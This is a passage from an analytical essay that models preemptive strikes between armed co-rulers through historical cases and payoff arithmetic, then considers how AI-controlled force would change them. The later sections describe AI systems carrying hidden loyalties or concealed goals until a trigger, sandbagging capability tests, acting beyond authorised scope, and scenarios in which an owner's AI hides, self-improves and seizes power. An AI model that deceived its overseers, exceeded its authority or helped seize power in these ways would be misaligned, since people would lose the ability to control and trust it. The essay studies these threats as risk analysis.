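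He believed that his life was in danger, and the *Le Monde* dispatches call his attack a "preemptive coup". They also conclude that the opposition had no intention of killing him, because it expected to get its way without bloodshed. If that is right, neither side's actual plans made the war necessary, and the security chief's report was a false alarm, like the seagull on the radar in Schelling's example.

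But Ali Nasir was also about to lose power peacefully. MERIP's *Moscow's Crisis Management* (1988) describes how South Yemen had removed earlier presidents. The changes in 1969 and 1980 were bloodless. The president who fell in 1978 died with several hundred supporters, but Halliday describes him as having first tried to seize power against the party's majority. So a president who accepted defeat could expect house arrest or exile. In the models' terms, V, the value of peace, had fallen sharply for Ali Nasir because he could no longer expect to keep ruling if peace continued. If V falls below 8 in the running example, striking is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to hold back.

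His movements suggest that he was not only trying to stay alive. While his guards did the shooting, he was out of the room and then in Abyan, his tribal stronghold. If he had feared only for his life, he could have gone there and stayed. He would have lost the capital and probably the presidency, which he evidently would not accept. Fear for his life probably settled the timing, but the prospect of losing office better explains his decision to kill.

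Forty years later Aden again had armed co-rulers who fell out. Yemen's internationally recognised government had an eight-seat Presidential Leadership Council, and some of its members had their own forces. One of these forces belonged to the Southern Transitional Council, a separatist movement that had controlled Aden since 2019. Tensions within the leadership council rose in late 2025 as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates competed for influence in the south, according to ACLED's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with a specialist at a conflict-monitoring organisation. The separatists expanded across southern and eastern Yemen. International IDEA's *Yemen* (2026), a democracy organisation's briefing, reports that forces aligned with the leadership council retook Aden on 7 January 2026. A week later the council dismissed its last Emirati-backed member, according to L'Orient Today's *Yemen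 separatist leader vows to continue struggle* (2026). The separatists moved first and wanted an independent south, so ambition explains this case better than fear does. They took territory but did not try to kill their colleagues in one morning, so the other side could withdraw and return with Saudi help.

### Kinshasa, 1998

In May 1997 a coalition of African governments and Congolese rebels overthrew Mobutu Sese Seko, who had ruled Zaire for 32 years. Laurent-Désiré Kabila became president of the renamed Democratic Republic of Congo. James Kabarebe, the Rwandan officer who had run the military campaign, became chief of staff of the Congolese army. For their book *Why Comrades Go to War*, Roessler and Harry Verhoeven spent two years interviewing people on both sides of the war that followed, according to African Arguments' *Africa's Great War Internal Dynamics*.

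*How a Dispute Between Comrades in Congo Sparked Africa's Deadliest War* (Wondo Omanyundu, 2017), an edited book extract, describes the conflict between Kabila and his chief of staff, Kabarebe. Kabila relied on a network of allies from his home region of Katanga. Kabarebe led a battalion of elite Rwandan troops in the capital and had the loyalty of the Congolese army's best brigade, stationed in the east. By mid-1998 guards were checking for weapons even at cabinet meetings. The two men argued over how to reorganise the army and how to stop insurgents from crossing into Rwanda from Congo. In July Kabila dismissed Kabarebe.

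Kabila then went to Cuba, and while he was away a rumour spread that Kabarebe planned to shoot down his plane on its return. The rumour was frightening because the shooting down of the Rwandan president's plane in 1994 had set off the genocide there. Kabila cut his visit short. On 27 July Kabarebe drove to the palace with heavily armed guards and demanded to see him. According to the extract, he wanted to deny the rumour and reason with Kabila, but to those inside the palace the visit must have looked like a threat. Near midnight state television broadcast an order for all foreign troops to leave within 48 hours.

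The Rwandans flew home the next day. On 2 August the eastern brigade rebelled, while Kabarebe seized four civilian aircraft and landed troops at a base near the Atlantic coast. They almost took the capital before Angola and Zimbabwe intervened. The war, and the hunger and disease it caused, killed an estimated three and a half to six million people, though other researchers have disputed figures of this size.

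Roessler and Verhoeven titled their chapter on the expulsion "Mzee's Pre-emptive Strike", using Kabila's nickname. His order was a first strike without a shot fired, because it removed the troops who could have reached him in minutes. It left in place the brigade in the east and Rwanda's own army. Kabila exchanged the risk of a palace coup for the risk of an invasion, as Roessler's argument predicts. According to a research summary, Verhoeven and Roessler's *When Comrades Go to War* blames misperception and the lack of institutions that could settle disputes among men who had become ministers and generals overnight.

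Kabila's fear may have been well founded. Another heading in the same chapter, "The Conspiracy: From 'Plan A' to 'Plan B'", suggests that the Rwandans were plotting against him before the order came. The interviews cannot fully settle this, because men on both sides had years to decide how to explain their actions.

Some explanations of the war do not depend on a surprise attack. *Conflict(s) in Eastern Democratic Republic of Congo* describes how many Congolese resented Kabila as a president whom foreigners had put in power, and demanded that he demote his Tutsi comrades. He could therefore expect to gain popularity by expelling the Rwandans even if they were harmless. *Explaining the Great War in Africa* (2013) puts more weight on regional politics. It argues that Rwanda and Uganda began the war to unseat Kabila, and that the war spread because each state's search for allies made others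 less secure.

Rwanda and Uganda also fought each other, although they had entered the war as old allies. Their troops clashed in the Congolese city of Kisangani in August 1999 and again in May and June 2000. The political scientist Henning Tamm attributes these clashes to competition for status. Armed partners can fight over status as well as out of fear, and someone who looked only at the timing and the mutual suspicion could easily confuse the two motives.

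Fear is still the better explanation for Kabila's order. He acted hastily, within two days of returning from a trip he had cut short, and in near secrecy with a few advisers. If he had mainly wanted popularity, he could have announced an orderly withdrawal. Rwanda's response is harder to explain by fear of Kabila himself, because he was much weaker than Rwanda's leaders. They feared the insurgents on their border, but trying to replace a president 1,500 kilometres away went well beyond guarding that border.

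### Khartoum, 2023

Sudan's rulers had purged armed partners before. Omar al-Bashir took power in a 1989 coup with the help of Hassan al-Turabi's Islamist movement, and forced Turabi out about ten years later. According to Bleck's review, the break came because Bashir and his vice-president, Ali Osman Taha, feared Turabi's network. Some members of that network came from Darfur, where rebellion broke out a few years later. Bashir's government armed local militias against the rebels and eventually turned some of these militias into a separate force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), commanded by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Bashir also meant the RSF to protect him against his own army.

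In April 2019, after months of protests, the army and the RSF removed Bashir together. The army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, became head of state, with Hemedti as his deputy. In October 2021 they pushed out the civilians they had agreed to share power with. Burhan's army had tanks, artillery and an air force. Hemedti commanded tens of thousands of fighters in light vehicles, many of them already inside the capital, and had his own income from gold.

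Both then accepted in principle that the RSF should become part of the regular army. The army wanted this to take about two years, and Hemedti wanted ten. They also disagreed over who would command the combined force in the meantime. In the days before the war the RSF sent troops to Merowe, an air base north of Khartoum, and the army called this illegal. On 15 April 2023 fighting broke out across the capital. RSF fighters attacked the airport, the presidential palace and Burhan's residence, and Burhan narrowly escaped.

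Each side said that the other had fired first, and outsiders have not established which did. The RSF claimed that the army had surrounded one of its camps that morning. The speed of the RSF's attacks on several targets suggests preparation, but a commander who feared an attack would also have had plans ready.

The timetable for integration probably mattered more than the first shot. Under the army's plan, Hemedti would have had no force of his own within two years. Burhan could then have dismissed him or worse, and Hemedti had no way to hold him to a promise of good treatment. Suppose Hemedti valued peace at 10 while he kept his force but expected only 5 after losing it. With F at 8, he would do better to fight while he could, even if he was sure that Burhan would not attack that spring. Burhan had similar reasons to worry about a ten-year delay, during which his rival could grow richer and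 better armed. Fear therefore explains this war well, but it was mostly fear of the coming years, and the hours before the fighting explain little more than why it started on a Saturday morning in April.

### How well did striking first work?

In the running example, a ruler who strikes first gets a payoff of 8. Attackers in the four cases seem to have expected something similar and often gotten less.

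| Case | Who moved first | What happened to the target | What happened to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow 1953 | Beria's colleagues | Arrested at once, executed later | Kept power without a fight |
| Aden 1986 | Ali Nasir | Several leaders dead, others escaped | Lost the war and fled |
| Kinshasa 1998 | Kabila, by expelling the Rwandans | Left, and attacked within a week | Kept the presidency but lost about half the country |
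| Khartoum 2023 | Disputed | Both commanders survived | Neither side won quickly |

Beria's troops did nothing to save him, because his colleagues had captured him, controlled the government and brought in the army. In Aden the dead men's followers fought harder once they knew what had happened. The difference seems to be whether soldiers and officials went on obeying after their leader was gone. Four cases are too few to give a probability, and failed attacks that start wars are easier to remember than quiet successes. But if a ruler thought F was 8 when it was really 5, his break-even probability was 56%, not the one third he believed. Some of these men may therefore have been wrong to strike even if they judged the danger correctly.

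### Three services that did not fight

The four cases were all chosen from those that ended in violence. Some armed co-rulers have kept the peace, and a theory of fear should also explain why.

In March 1976 the commanders of Argentina's army, navy and air force overthrew the government and formed a junta. General Jorge Videla, the army's commander, became president. Admiral Emilio Massera commanded the navy and Brigadier Orlando Agosti the air force. Each service took roughly a third of the ministries, provincial governorships and broadcasting stations. A commission of nine officers, three from each service, took over much of the work of the dissolved Congress.

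The commanders of Argentina's military junta had good reason to distrust one another. In April 1963 the navy had joined a revolt against the government, and army tanks had overrun a naval air base. Admiral Massera, the navy's commander, had large political ambitions and was hostile to General Videla, the army's commander. A main dispute was whether one man should be both president and commander of the army. They settled it in 1978, when Videla kept the presidency and gave up his command. Massera retired from the navy the same year. In 1981 the army replaced the president, General Roberto Viola, without firing a shot. After Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, the army chose the next president against the wishes of the other two services, which walked out of the junta but did not fight.

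The junta's forces did kill thousands of Argentines. That campaign against the left gave the three services a common enemy and a common crime to hide, which may partly explain why they did not attack one another. They may also have held back because none of them could disable the others overnight. Ships, tanks and aircraft were spread over a large country under thousands of officers, so W − S was probably small. Commanders also retired on a timetable and expected to live comfortably afterwards, which limited what each could lose by waiting. The coalition models fit this case less well, since the army was by far the largest service and they imply that it would have removed the other two.

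One case cannot show which of these conditions mattered, but there is wider evidence from Africa. *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, by Roessler and Ohls, examines when rival groups there share a government without an outside guarantor. They did so only when both groups were strong enough to threaten to recapture the state if excluded. A ruler who faces a strong rival reluctantly accepts the risk of a coup, because excluding the rival would bring a civil war that the ruler might lose. The rival hesitates to seize full control for the same reason. In terms of the models, F is low for both because a first strike does not end the fight.

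Kabila's expulsion of Rwandan troops does not easily fit this pattern, because Rwanda had just shown that it could put an army in Kinshasa. Perhaps he was already counting on help from Angola, or perhaps he thought that the men in his own capital would kill him before any civil war could begin. If he feared being killed first, a rival's ability to return in strength does not protect co-rulers who can attack each other within minutes.

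South Yemen also had crises that ended without shooting, though the events of 1986 make them easy to overlook. The party removed presidents peacefully in 1969 and 1980 and, if the survivor's story is right, settled another crisis by talking in 1985. The same small group of armed men in the same city kept the peace several times under conditions fairly similar to those of January 1986, as one would expect in a stag hunt.

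### What leaders' own accounts are worth

On the afternoon of the massacre in Aden, the official radio announced that four members of the Politburo had attempted to assassinate President Ali Nasir, and that a special committee had tried and executed them. There had been no trial, and two of the four were still alive. Ali Nasir's side had recorded the message beforehand, so his claim of self-defence was part of the planned attack.

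Nearly every attacker claims self-defence. On the eve of invading Poland in 1939, Germany staged a raid on one of its own radio stations, and Hitler told the Reichstag the next day that his troops were returning fire. Frightened and greedy rulers alike will say that the other ruler was about to strike, so the claim is weak evidence of fear. Suppose that 30% of first strikes come from fear, that 95% of frightened attackers claim self-defence, and that 90% of other attackers do too. An observer who hears the claim should then raise the probability of fear from 30% to about 31%.

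Winners also control much of the evidence. The detailed story of the briefcase and the tea comes from men who had just taken power and who, according to the Los Angeles Times, were running a propaganda campaign against the loser. The story is probably true in outline, since journalists saw the bullet-riddled chairs and the bloodstained carpet. But that evidence shows only where the shooting took place, not what Ali Nasir believed that morning or whether his opponents had plans of their own. Halliday, writing soon afterwards, would not say who had fired first or why. In Moscow, the men who arrested Beria wrote the charges against him. They also accused him of being a foreign spy, which makes their claim that he was planning a coup less credible.

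A confession of ambition is usually better evidence than a claim of fear, because it reflects badly on the speaker, but even this depends on the occasion. In 1982 the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet just before the 1967 war, said that the Egyptian troops in Sinai had not proved that Egypt was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack. He was defending his invasion of Lebanon, and by describing 1967 as a war of choice he could present Lebanon as another respectable war of the same kind. His remark weakens one of the three cases on Reiter's list but doesn't remove it, since Israel's leaders in 1967 might have been frightened and still have had a choice.

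Ali Nasir may have sincerely believed his security chief's report, but the report may still have been wrong. Security chiefs gain influence when their rulers are afraid, and a chief who fails to report a real plot suffers much worse consequences than one who reports a false one. A ruler can therefore attack out of real fear of a plot that exists only in his security service's reports.

A ruler's actions before an attack are better evidence of whether he acted from fear than his statements afterwards. A ruler who is mainly afraid should first try less drastic ways of becoming safe, such as changing his guards, staying away from meetings or sending his family abroad. He should also accept a settlement that leaves his rival in place but harmless. Kabila partly passes this test, because he sent the Rwandans home and did not arrest them. Ali Nasir had already made himself safe when his guards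 opened fire.

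## How AI-controlled force changes the payoffs

Ali Nasir needed guards who would shoot his colleagues and an army that would accept the result, and he lost because much of the army refused to. A ruler with AI-controlled force could do without most of these people. His colleagues could too, so the effect on the chance of a first strike is not obvious.

No ruler has such a force yet, so most arguments about it concern machines that nobody has built. Nearly all of these arguments also concern states with nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on that subject, finds logical arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence to decide between them. Applying these arguments to A, B and C requires a further inference.

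### The gain from surprise

A simple gamble reproduces the payoffs of the running example. Suppose that ruling alone is worth 10 to A, the same as joint rule, and that being overthrown is worth −2. A surprise attack succeeds five times in six, and when it fails the intended victim wins. The attacker can then expect ⅚ × 10 − ⅙ × 2 = 8 and the victim can expect 0. If both attack at once, each has an even chance, which is worth 4. Now let s be the chance that a surprise attack succeeds. V − F is 12 × (1 − s) and W − S is 12 × (s − ½), so the break-even probability is

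2 × (1 − s).

Each percentage point that AI adds to the success of surprise therefore takes two points off the suspicion A can tolerate before striking pays.

Those who expect AI to favour the attacker point mainly to speed and cyber attack. According to *Against racing to AGI*, autonomous weapons could knock out command and control especially quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that advanced AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, for example through cyberwarfare that completely disables a rival's ability to retaliate. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a "wonder weapon" that would do much the same. Forethought describes the most specific mechanism. If one company's AI designs most military systems in a hurry, it may reuse the same software in many of them, and a few flaws could then let a single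 hacker compromise the majority. This should worry co-rulers of one country more than rival states, because co-rulers may well buy from the same maker.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that disarming a nuclear power takes thousands of uncertain steps, which all have to work the first time and which nobody can rehearse. He doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the probability of success, or predict the plan of a general who chooses by tossing a coin in private. A state with a brilliant design for a drone swarm would also still need factories, production lines and a military organisation that can use it.

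Much of this is less reassuring for a co-ruler, because Fearon has in mind submarines at sea and missiles on trucks. A may be able to disarm B just by killing him, and B works nearby and has habits A has known for years. B can choose at random where he sleeps each night, but he still has to attend meetings.

Suppose AI makes surprise nearly decisive, raising s from five in six to 95%. F becomes 9.4, S becomes −1.4 and W stays at 4. A's break-even probability falls from one third to 10%.

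When surprise attacks are more decisive, a ruler can also gain a motive to attack a harmless colleague where he had none before. Suppose A values ruling alone at 11 and peace at 10. If a strike succeeds five times in six, he can expect about 8.8 from attacking. If it succeeds 95% of the time, he can expect 10.35. Attacking becomes better for him than peace once the success rate passes about 92%.

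A ruler acts on his estimate of his chance of success, which may be wrong. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Both sides could therefore expect to win. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had compromised its systems. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

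### What a dead ruler's machines would do

Soldiers who lose their ruler decide for themselves what to do. Beria's troops did nothing, while Ali Antar's followers fought harder. Robots would do whatever someone had specified beforehand, and there are at least three possibilities. If B's robots stop when B dies, A needs only to kill B to disarm his side. If they pass to a deputy, killing B does not disarm his side, but B now has a deputy who would gain from his death. If they retaliate against the killer, A may kill B and then be killed himself.

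Retaliation of this kind has a precedent in Perimeter, a system built by the Soviet Union and often known as the dead hand. According to most accounts cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Perimeter would contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It did not use machine learning, and it left the last step to people.

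Revenge does nothing for a ruler who is already dead, so it leaves S much as it was. What it changes is F, the payoff to the attacker, and through F it protects the ruler while he is alive. In the gamble above, let r be the chance that the loser's surviving machines destroy the winner, who then also ends up with −2. The break-even probability becomes

(2 − 2s × (1 − r)) ÷ (1 + r).

| Chance that surprise succeeds (s) | Chance that the loser's force destroys the winner (r) | F | W | S | Break-even probability |
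|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 6 (running example) | 0% | 8 | 4 | 0 | 33% |
| 95% | 0% | 9.4 | 4 | −1.4 | 10% |
| 95% | 50% | 3.7 | 1 | −1.7 | 70% |
| 95% | 90% | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.9 | 95% |
| 95% | 100% | −2 | −2 | −2 | 100% |

In the second row, AI makes surprise decisive. In the last, AI guarantees retaliation, so A gains nothing by striking even if he is certain that B is about to strike. The middle rows matter more in practice. A retaliation system that works only half the time raises the break-even probability from 10% to 70%, even though surprise is as effective as before. Peace between two equally placed rulers survives small doubts about the payoffs only if the break-even probability is above 50%.

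Tan reaches the same conclusion with a formula for nuclear states. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π, where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's ability to retaliate. With I = 10 and D = 100, the prize must exceed about 22 if π is 90%, 120 if it is 50%, and 1,000 if it is 10%. In Tan's AGI race, the threat of retaliation does not deter a first strike because the loser cannot retaliate.

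It is unclear whether co-rulers could have a dependable dead hand. The same cyber attack that kills B might disable it. The system also has to identify the attacker correctly, and with three rulers it could be tricked. C could kill A and leave evidence pointing to B, and A's machines would then destroy B, C's last rival. The system can fire by mistake, too. If each ruler's system has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, two rulers face an 18% chance of a needless war within ten years, and five rulers about 40%.

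A ruler's need for such a system depends on how safe he feels. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear states confident in their ability to retaliate have little reason to take risks with AI, while vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation. If the same holds inside a government, the weakest co-ruler would be the first to hand the decision to a machine, and the others would then have to fear the machine's errors.

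### Seeing an attack coming

A surprise attack depends on the victim not noticing it in time. If A's and B's sensors each catch half of the other's attacks early enough to turn them into an even fight, then in the decisive case F falls from 9.4 to 6.7 and S rises from −1.4 to 1.3. The break-even probability rises from 10% to 55%, so good warning could undo most of the harm that a decisive first strike does.

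AI would help the watcher track vehicles, because drones can follow them for days and algorithms can combine many sources of information quickly enough to locate them in almost real time. Recognizing an attack sooner would also give a leader more time to think before responding. But the uses of this information are hard to separate, because A can use the same cameras to see that B's robots have left their depot and to locate B himself.

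The attacker would gain new ways to hide. Building an army today takes many people over a long time, and Forethought argues that AI able to design and make weapons without human workers could do it quickly and in secret. The owner of an AI system could also tell it to perform badly in tests to hide how capable it was. Even the attack itself might be hard to recognize. *Pathways to collapse* describes a faction that controls the government's essential AI systems and uses them in a disputed succession, perhaps by steadily expanding its own discretion. B might find out only afterward that A's systems decide which of his orders are carried out.

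The next two points are inferences from the nature of robots and have no source in this literature. First, a human force has to cancel leave and issue ammunition before it attacks, and informers notice. Robots that are always ready can attack without any such preparations. Second, drones launched from nearby leave their targets little time to move. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* doubts that better tracking will let an attacker reliably destroy mobile missile launchers, because they will have moved by the time a strike arrives. But a drone launched from the next district arrives in a minute or two.

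Evidence is mixed on whether people catch the errors of automated warning systems. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported an American missile attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. If an algorithm had replaced him, nobody would have been there to doubt the report. But keeping a person in that role does not fully solve the problem. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automatic aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

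An algorithm that watched for a colleague's coup would also be handicapped by having only invented examples to train on. According to Forethought, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but robots carried out none of them.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

As in Schelling's first model, a known chance of an attack that no ruler ordered ends the peace once it passes the break-even probability. With human armies, that chance came mostly from accidents and madmen, but AI-controlled force adds other causes.

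Automated systems could start a war simply by reacting to each other. In a chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which such systems do great harm before any person understands what is happening. For example, A's sensors detect B's drones taking off for an exercise, A's drones take off to shadow them, and B's drones treat this as an attack, even though each system may be following its instructions.

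C could also hack B's robots and send them against A, so that A and B fight each other. A third possibility is hidden loyalty. Forethought worries that the head of an AI company could have his systems build secret loyalty to him into every later generation, including military systems. If all the co-rulers bought from that company, he would be another ruler they didn't know about. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until a trigger appears, but Forethought says today's versions are crude, easy to discover and hard to make. The rest of this mechanism concerns future systems.

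The evidence that AI systems exceed their instructions is more direct. In 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. Rendall and colleagues see such behaviour as a sign of a wider difficulty in getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. None of these agents commanded an army, so the incidents show that the failure is possible but are weak evidence of how often it would happen among robots that had passed military tests.

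If surprise is decisive and nobody can retaliate, a 10% chance that B's force will attack without orders is enough to make A strike, even though A knows that B would never choose war. If A faces four such rulers whose forces fail independently, a 2.6% chance for each is enough.

Armies have reasons to prevent this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that militaries want weapons that work, dislike giving up control over them and test them strictly. It also argues that the danger will be greatest early on, when people trust a new technology too much. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries mistook friendly aircraft for enemies, and their crews trusted the identification. Co-rulers who suspected each other might cut testing short.

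Unreliable machines can also make a ruler hesitate, like the burglar's wet ammunition. In an online discussion of Forethought's report, one participant argued that anybody who uses AI to seize power makes it easy for the AI to keep that power, because he has to trust his systems completely and cannot ask other people to check them when most oppose what he is doing. Suppose A believes there is a 20% chance that the winner's machines will turn on him after any fight. His break-even probability in the running example then rises from one third to 56%. This assumes the machines are dangerous only after a fight. If they might also rebel in peacetime, V falls too.

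### Shared wealth and an indivisible prize

AI could make joint rule much more valuable. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that a century of technological progress might fit into a decade, and that scarcity might largely disappear as a cause of conflict. They also cite doubts about how fast an economy can absorb new ideas. If the optimists are right, co-rulers would have far more to lose by fighting, but also more to gain by winning.

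Which effect is stronger depends on how much a ruler values doubling his wealth. Suppose wealth x gives him a satisfaction of x ÷ (1 + x), which rises quickly and then levels off, and being overthrown gives him 0. Two rulers share all wealth equally. If total wealth is 2, each has a satisfaction of 0.5 in peace and would have 0.67 as sole ruler, so attacking a rival who poses no threat is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. If total wealth is 20, each has 0.91 in peace and would have 0.95 as sole ruler, so the attack has to succeed more than 95% of the time. At 200, it has to succeed more than 99.5% of the time.

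Great wealth therefore almost removes the predatory motive in this example. It does much less to reduce fear, because a ruler who waits too long is killed whether he is rich or poor. If a surprise attack succeeds five times in six, the break-even probability is 27% when the total is 20. It rises towards one third as the rulers get richer but never exceeds it.

Even the first result fails if a ruler wants something he cannot share. Two rulers can split a budget, but only one can have the final say on the constitution or choose the next ruler. Glory, Hobbes's other cause of quarrel, is similar. Advanced AI might make such prizes larger, because whoever held power when it arrived might keep it for a very long time. A ruler who cared only about keeping power would not accept a share of wealth instead, however large.

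### Fewer accomplices

When Khrushchev plotted against Beria, he had to approach his colleagues one at a time, and any of them could have told Beria. If a plot needs ten officers and each has a 10% chance of warning the target, it stays secret 35% of the time. If the attacker needs only two technicians, it stays secret 81% of the time, and if he can give the order alone, nobody can betray him or refuse. This change has the simplest grounds because it follows from the definition of AI-controlled force, though it still assumes that armies will let machines replace the people.

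AI-controlled force also makes silence less informative. Say A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is plotting, and a month passes without a warning from inside B's staff. If a plot would need ten officers, A can lower his estimate to under 4%. If it would need two, he can lower it only to about 8%. If B needs nobody, A's estimate stays at 10%. Rulers who were once reassured by hearing no rumours would lose that reassurance, even if none of them had bad intentions.

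On the other hand, a ruler with a small staff has fewer people who can frighten him. Ali Nasir's security chief, for example, told him of a plot that may not have existed. An AI system has no career to protect, but its maker may have interests of its own, and one of the ruler's colleagues may have tampered with it.

One argument about coups does not apply easily to co-rulers. In episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI risk, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, says that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only about 10% of an automated army. The other 90% would do nothing if their designers had told them to stay out of constitutional crises. He relies on a theory that coups succeed by convincing soldiers that the outcome is already settled, which is why plotters seize radio stations. But B's robots obey B regardless of who seems to be winning, so A has to defeat them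 or get round them. The argument applies only if B's force is designed to go idle when B is dead or out of contact.

### Would several people with obedient AI strike first?

The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that we should expect disaster even if we learn to align AI, meaning to get it to do what someone intends. It predicts that the first AGIs will probably follow the orders of particular people, because the people in charge like power and because obedience is easier to build than good values. If progress is gradual, nobody will be able to stop others from acquiring such systems without great risk or bloodshed. Sooner or later, the essay argues, one owner will tell his AI to hide, build factories that build more factories, improve itself and attack when it has a plan that works. It concludes that the "first one to pull the stops probably wins" and that owners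 who hope for peace will lose to a more aggressive owner.

The essay calls this a prisoner's dilemma, which it is for an owner who would rather rule alone. For owners who hope for peace, it is a stag hunt. In the terms of Baliga and Sjöström's model, the ruthless owners are the hawks who start the fear spiral. The argument therefore holds even if only a few owners are hawks, as long as attacks succeed close to 100% of the time and bring no retaliation. A footnote adds Eli Tyre's condition that the decisive technology must favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and must be cheap or quiet to develop.

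Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. A commenter on *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI* thinks that a hundred owners could not keep the peace for more than a few years, because it is physically easier to blow things up than to build things that resist explosions. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney stresses commitment problems. A state about to get far superior AI cannot credibly promise not to exploit it, so its rivals may prefer to fight beforehand. Brundage notes that the Cold War rivals had years to develop deterrence and diplomatic habits, whereas AI might change the balance of power within weeks or months.

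The opposite case starts from nuclear weapons. Fearon points out that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Once a state can retaliate, he argues, conflict is less like a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and more like an auction, in which the sides bid by accepting the risk of nuclear war. He sees no way for AGI to change this unless it could carry out a perfect disarming strike or provide an almost perfect defence. In a commentary on the AGI race between the United States and China, LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that the winner will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that AGI is a grave danger whoever wins if it undermines deterrence.

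After its author's discussion with readers, even the pessimistic essay allows that a handful of very powerful AIs under a few governments could coexist, though not indefinitely unless they found new ways to coordinate. It notes that nine nuclear powers have coexisted so far. It also considers a coalition of AIs that would watch everybody and prevent new rivals from arising.

A more ambitious alternative is a shared institution. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* proposes that an owner tell his obedient AI to become one that serves the combined goals of all humanity, and invite others to join. If keeping up with a large alliance is hard, few will want to stay outside it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which would address Delaney's objection. No such AI or commitment exists.

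Those who expect first strikes and those who expect deterrence disagree mainly about whether a victim's force could survive and retaliate. The first group thinks a sufficiently intelligent attacker will find a way to prevent this, and the second thinks there are limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For states, the case for deterrence seems stronger at present, because the submarines and missiles already exist and the weapon that would defeat them does not. Co-rulers have no equivalent, because a ruler cannot threaten a co-ruler's offices with a nuclear weapon when his own are on the same street, and no ruler has yet had a force that would reliably avenge him.

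Co-rulers would have to build their deterrents after they had begun to fear each other. If A's retaliation system will be ready in June and B's only in September, A can strike B in the months between without fear of retaliation. B can foresee this in May, which gives B a reason to strike first. Rulers who ally behind one shared AI face the same problem, because each has to give up command of his own force, and whoever does so first is exposed until the others follow.

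## Agreements that could make restraint safe

A and B both prefer restraint to a fight, so they could agree to share power and never attack each other. Because fighting destroys things, some division would always leave both better off than a war. States are in the same position, and Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem that A, B and C also face.

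### When a peaceful division exists

Suppose A and B share something worth 1, and the winner of a fight takes all of it. A wins with probability 0.8 if he strikes first and 0.3 if B does, so B wins with probability 0.7 if he strikes first and 0.2 if A does. Each ruler also loses something by fighting, whoever wins.

If that cost is 0.1 each, A can expect 0.7 from a surprise attack and B can expect 0.6. Neither will respect a division that gives him less, and the two claims add up to 1.3, so no deal can hold. If the cost is 0.3 each, A can expect 0.5 from attacking and B 0.4, so any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6 satisfies both.

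Fearon's general condition is that a self-enforcing division exists only if

(A's chance if he strikes first) − (A's chance if B does) < A's cost + B's cost.

The gap here is 0.5, and the combined costs are 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

Even in the first case, both rulers prefer peace to a war in which they attack simultaneously. If A has a 55% chance of winning such a war, A can expect 0.45 and B 0.35. A peaceful division of 0.55 to 0.45 gives each of them 0.1 more. But A could get 0.7 by breaking the agreement and attacking first, so he would. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Meeting every day doesn't solve this, because whoever is shot can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

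A first-strike advantage matters here only as far as it changes who wins. Fearon shows that if attacking only means smaller losses than defending, the range of possible deals shrinks but the commitment problem doesn't arise. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, war may even become less attractive to a side that cares mostly about survival. AI-controlled force could have this effect on a co-ruler who would rather safely keep a third of the power than gamble for all of it.

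Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he found no sign that they thought this made war unavoidable. They had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that a large advantage narrows the range of deals and so makes other quarrels more dangerous. Co-rulers who acquired AI-controlled force within a few months would have no such history of peace to reassure them.

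A narrow bargaining range is also a problem if the prize can't be divided finely. With costs of 0.3, an equal split leaves A indifferent between peace and attack, so he needs slightly more than half to prefer peace. The rulers can divide a budget 55 to 45, but they may find it harder to divide the right to appoint judges or command the border guard. Argentina's three armed services had enough ministries to divide among themselves.

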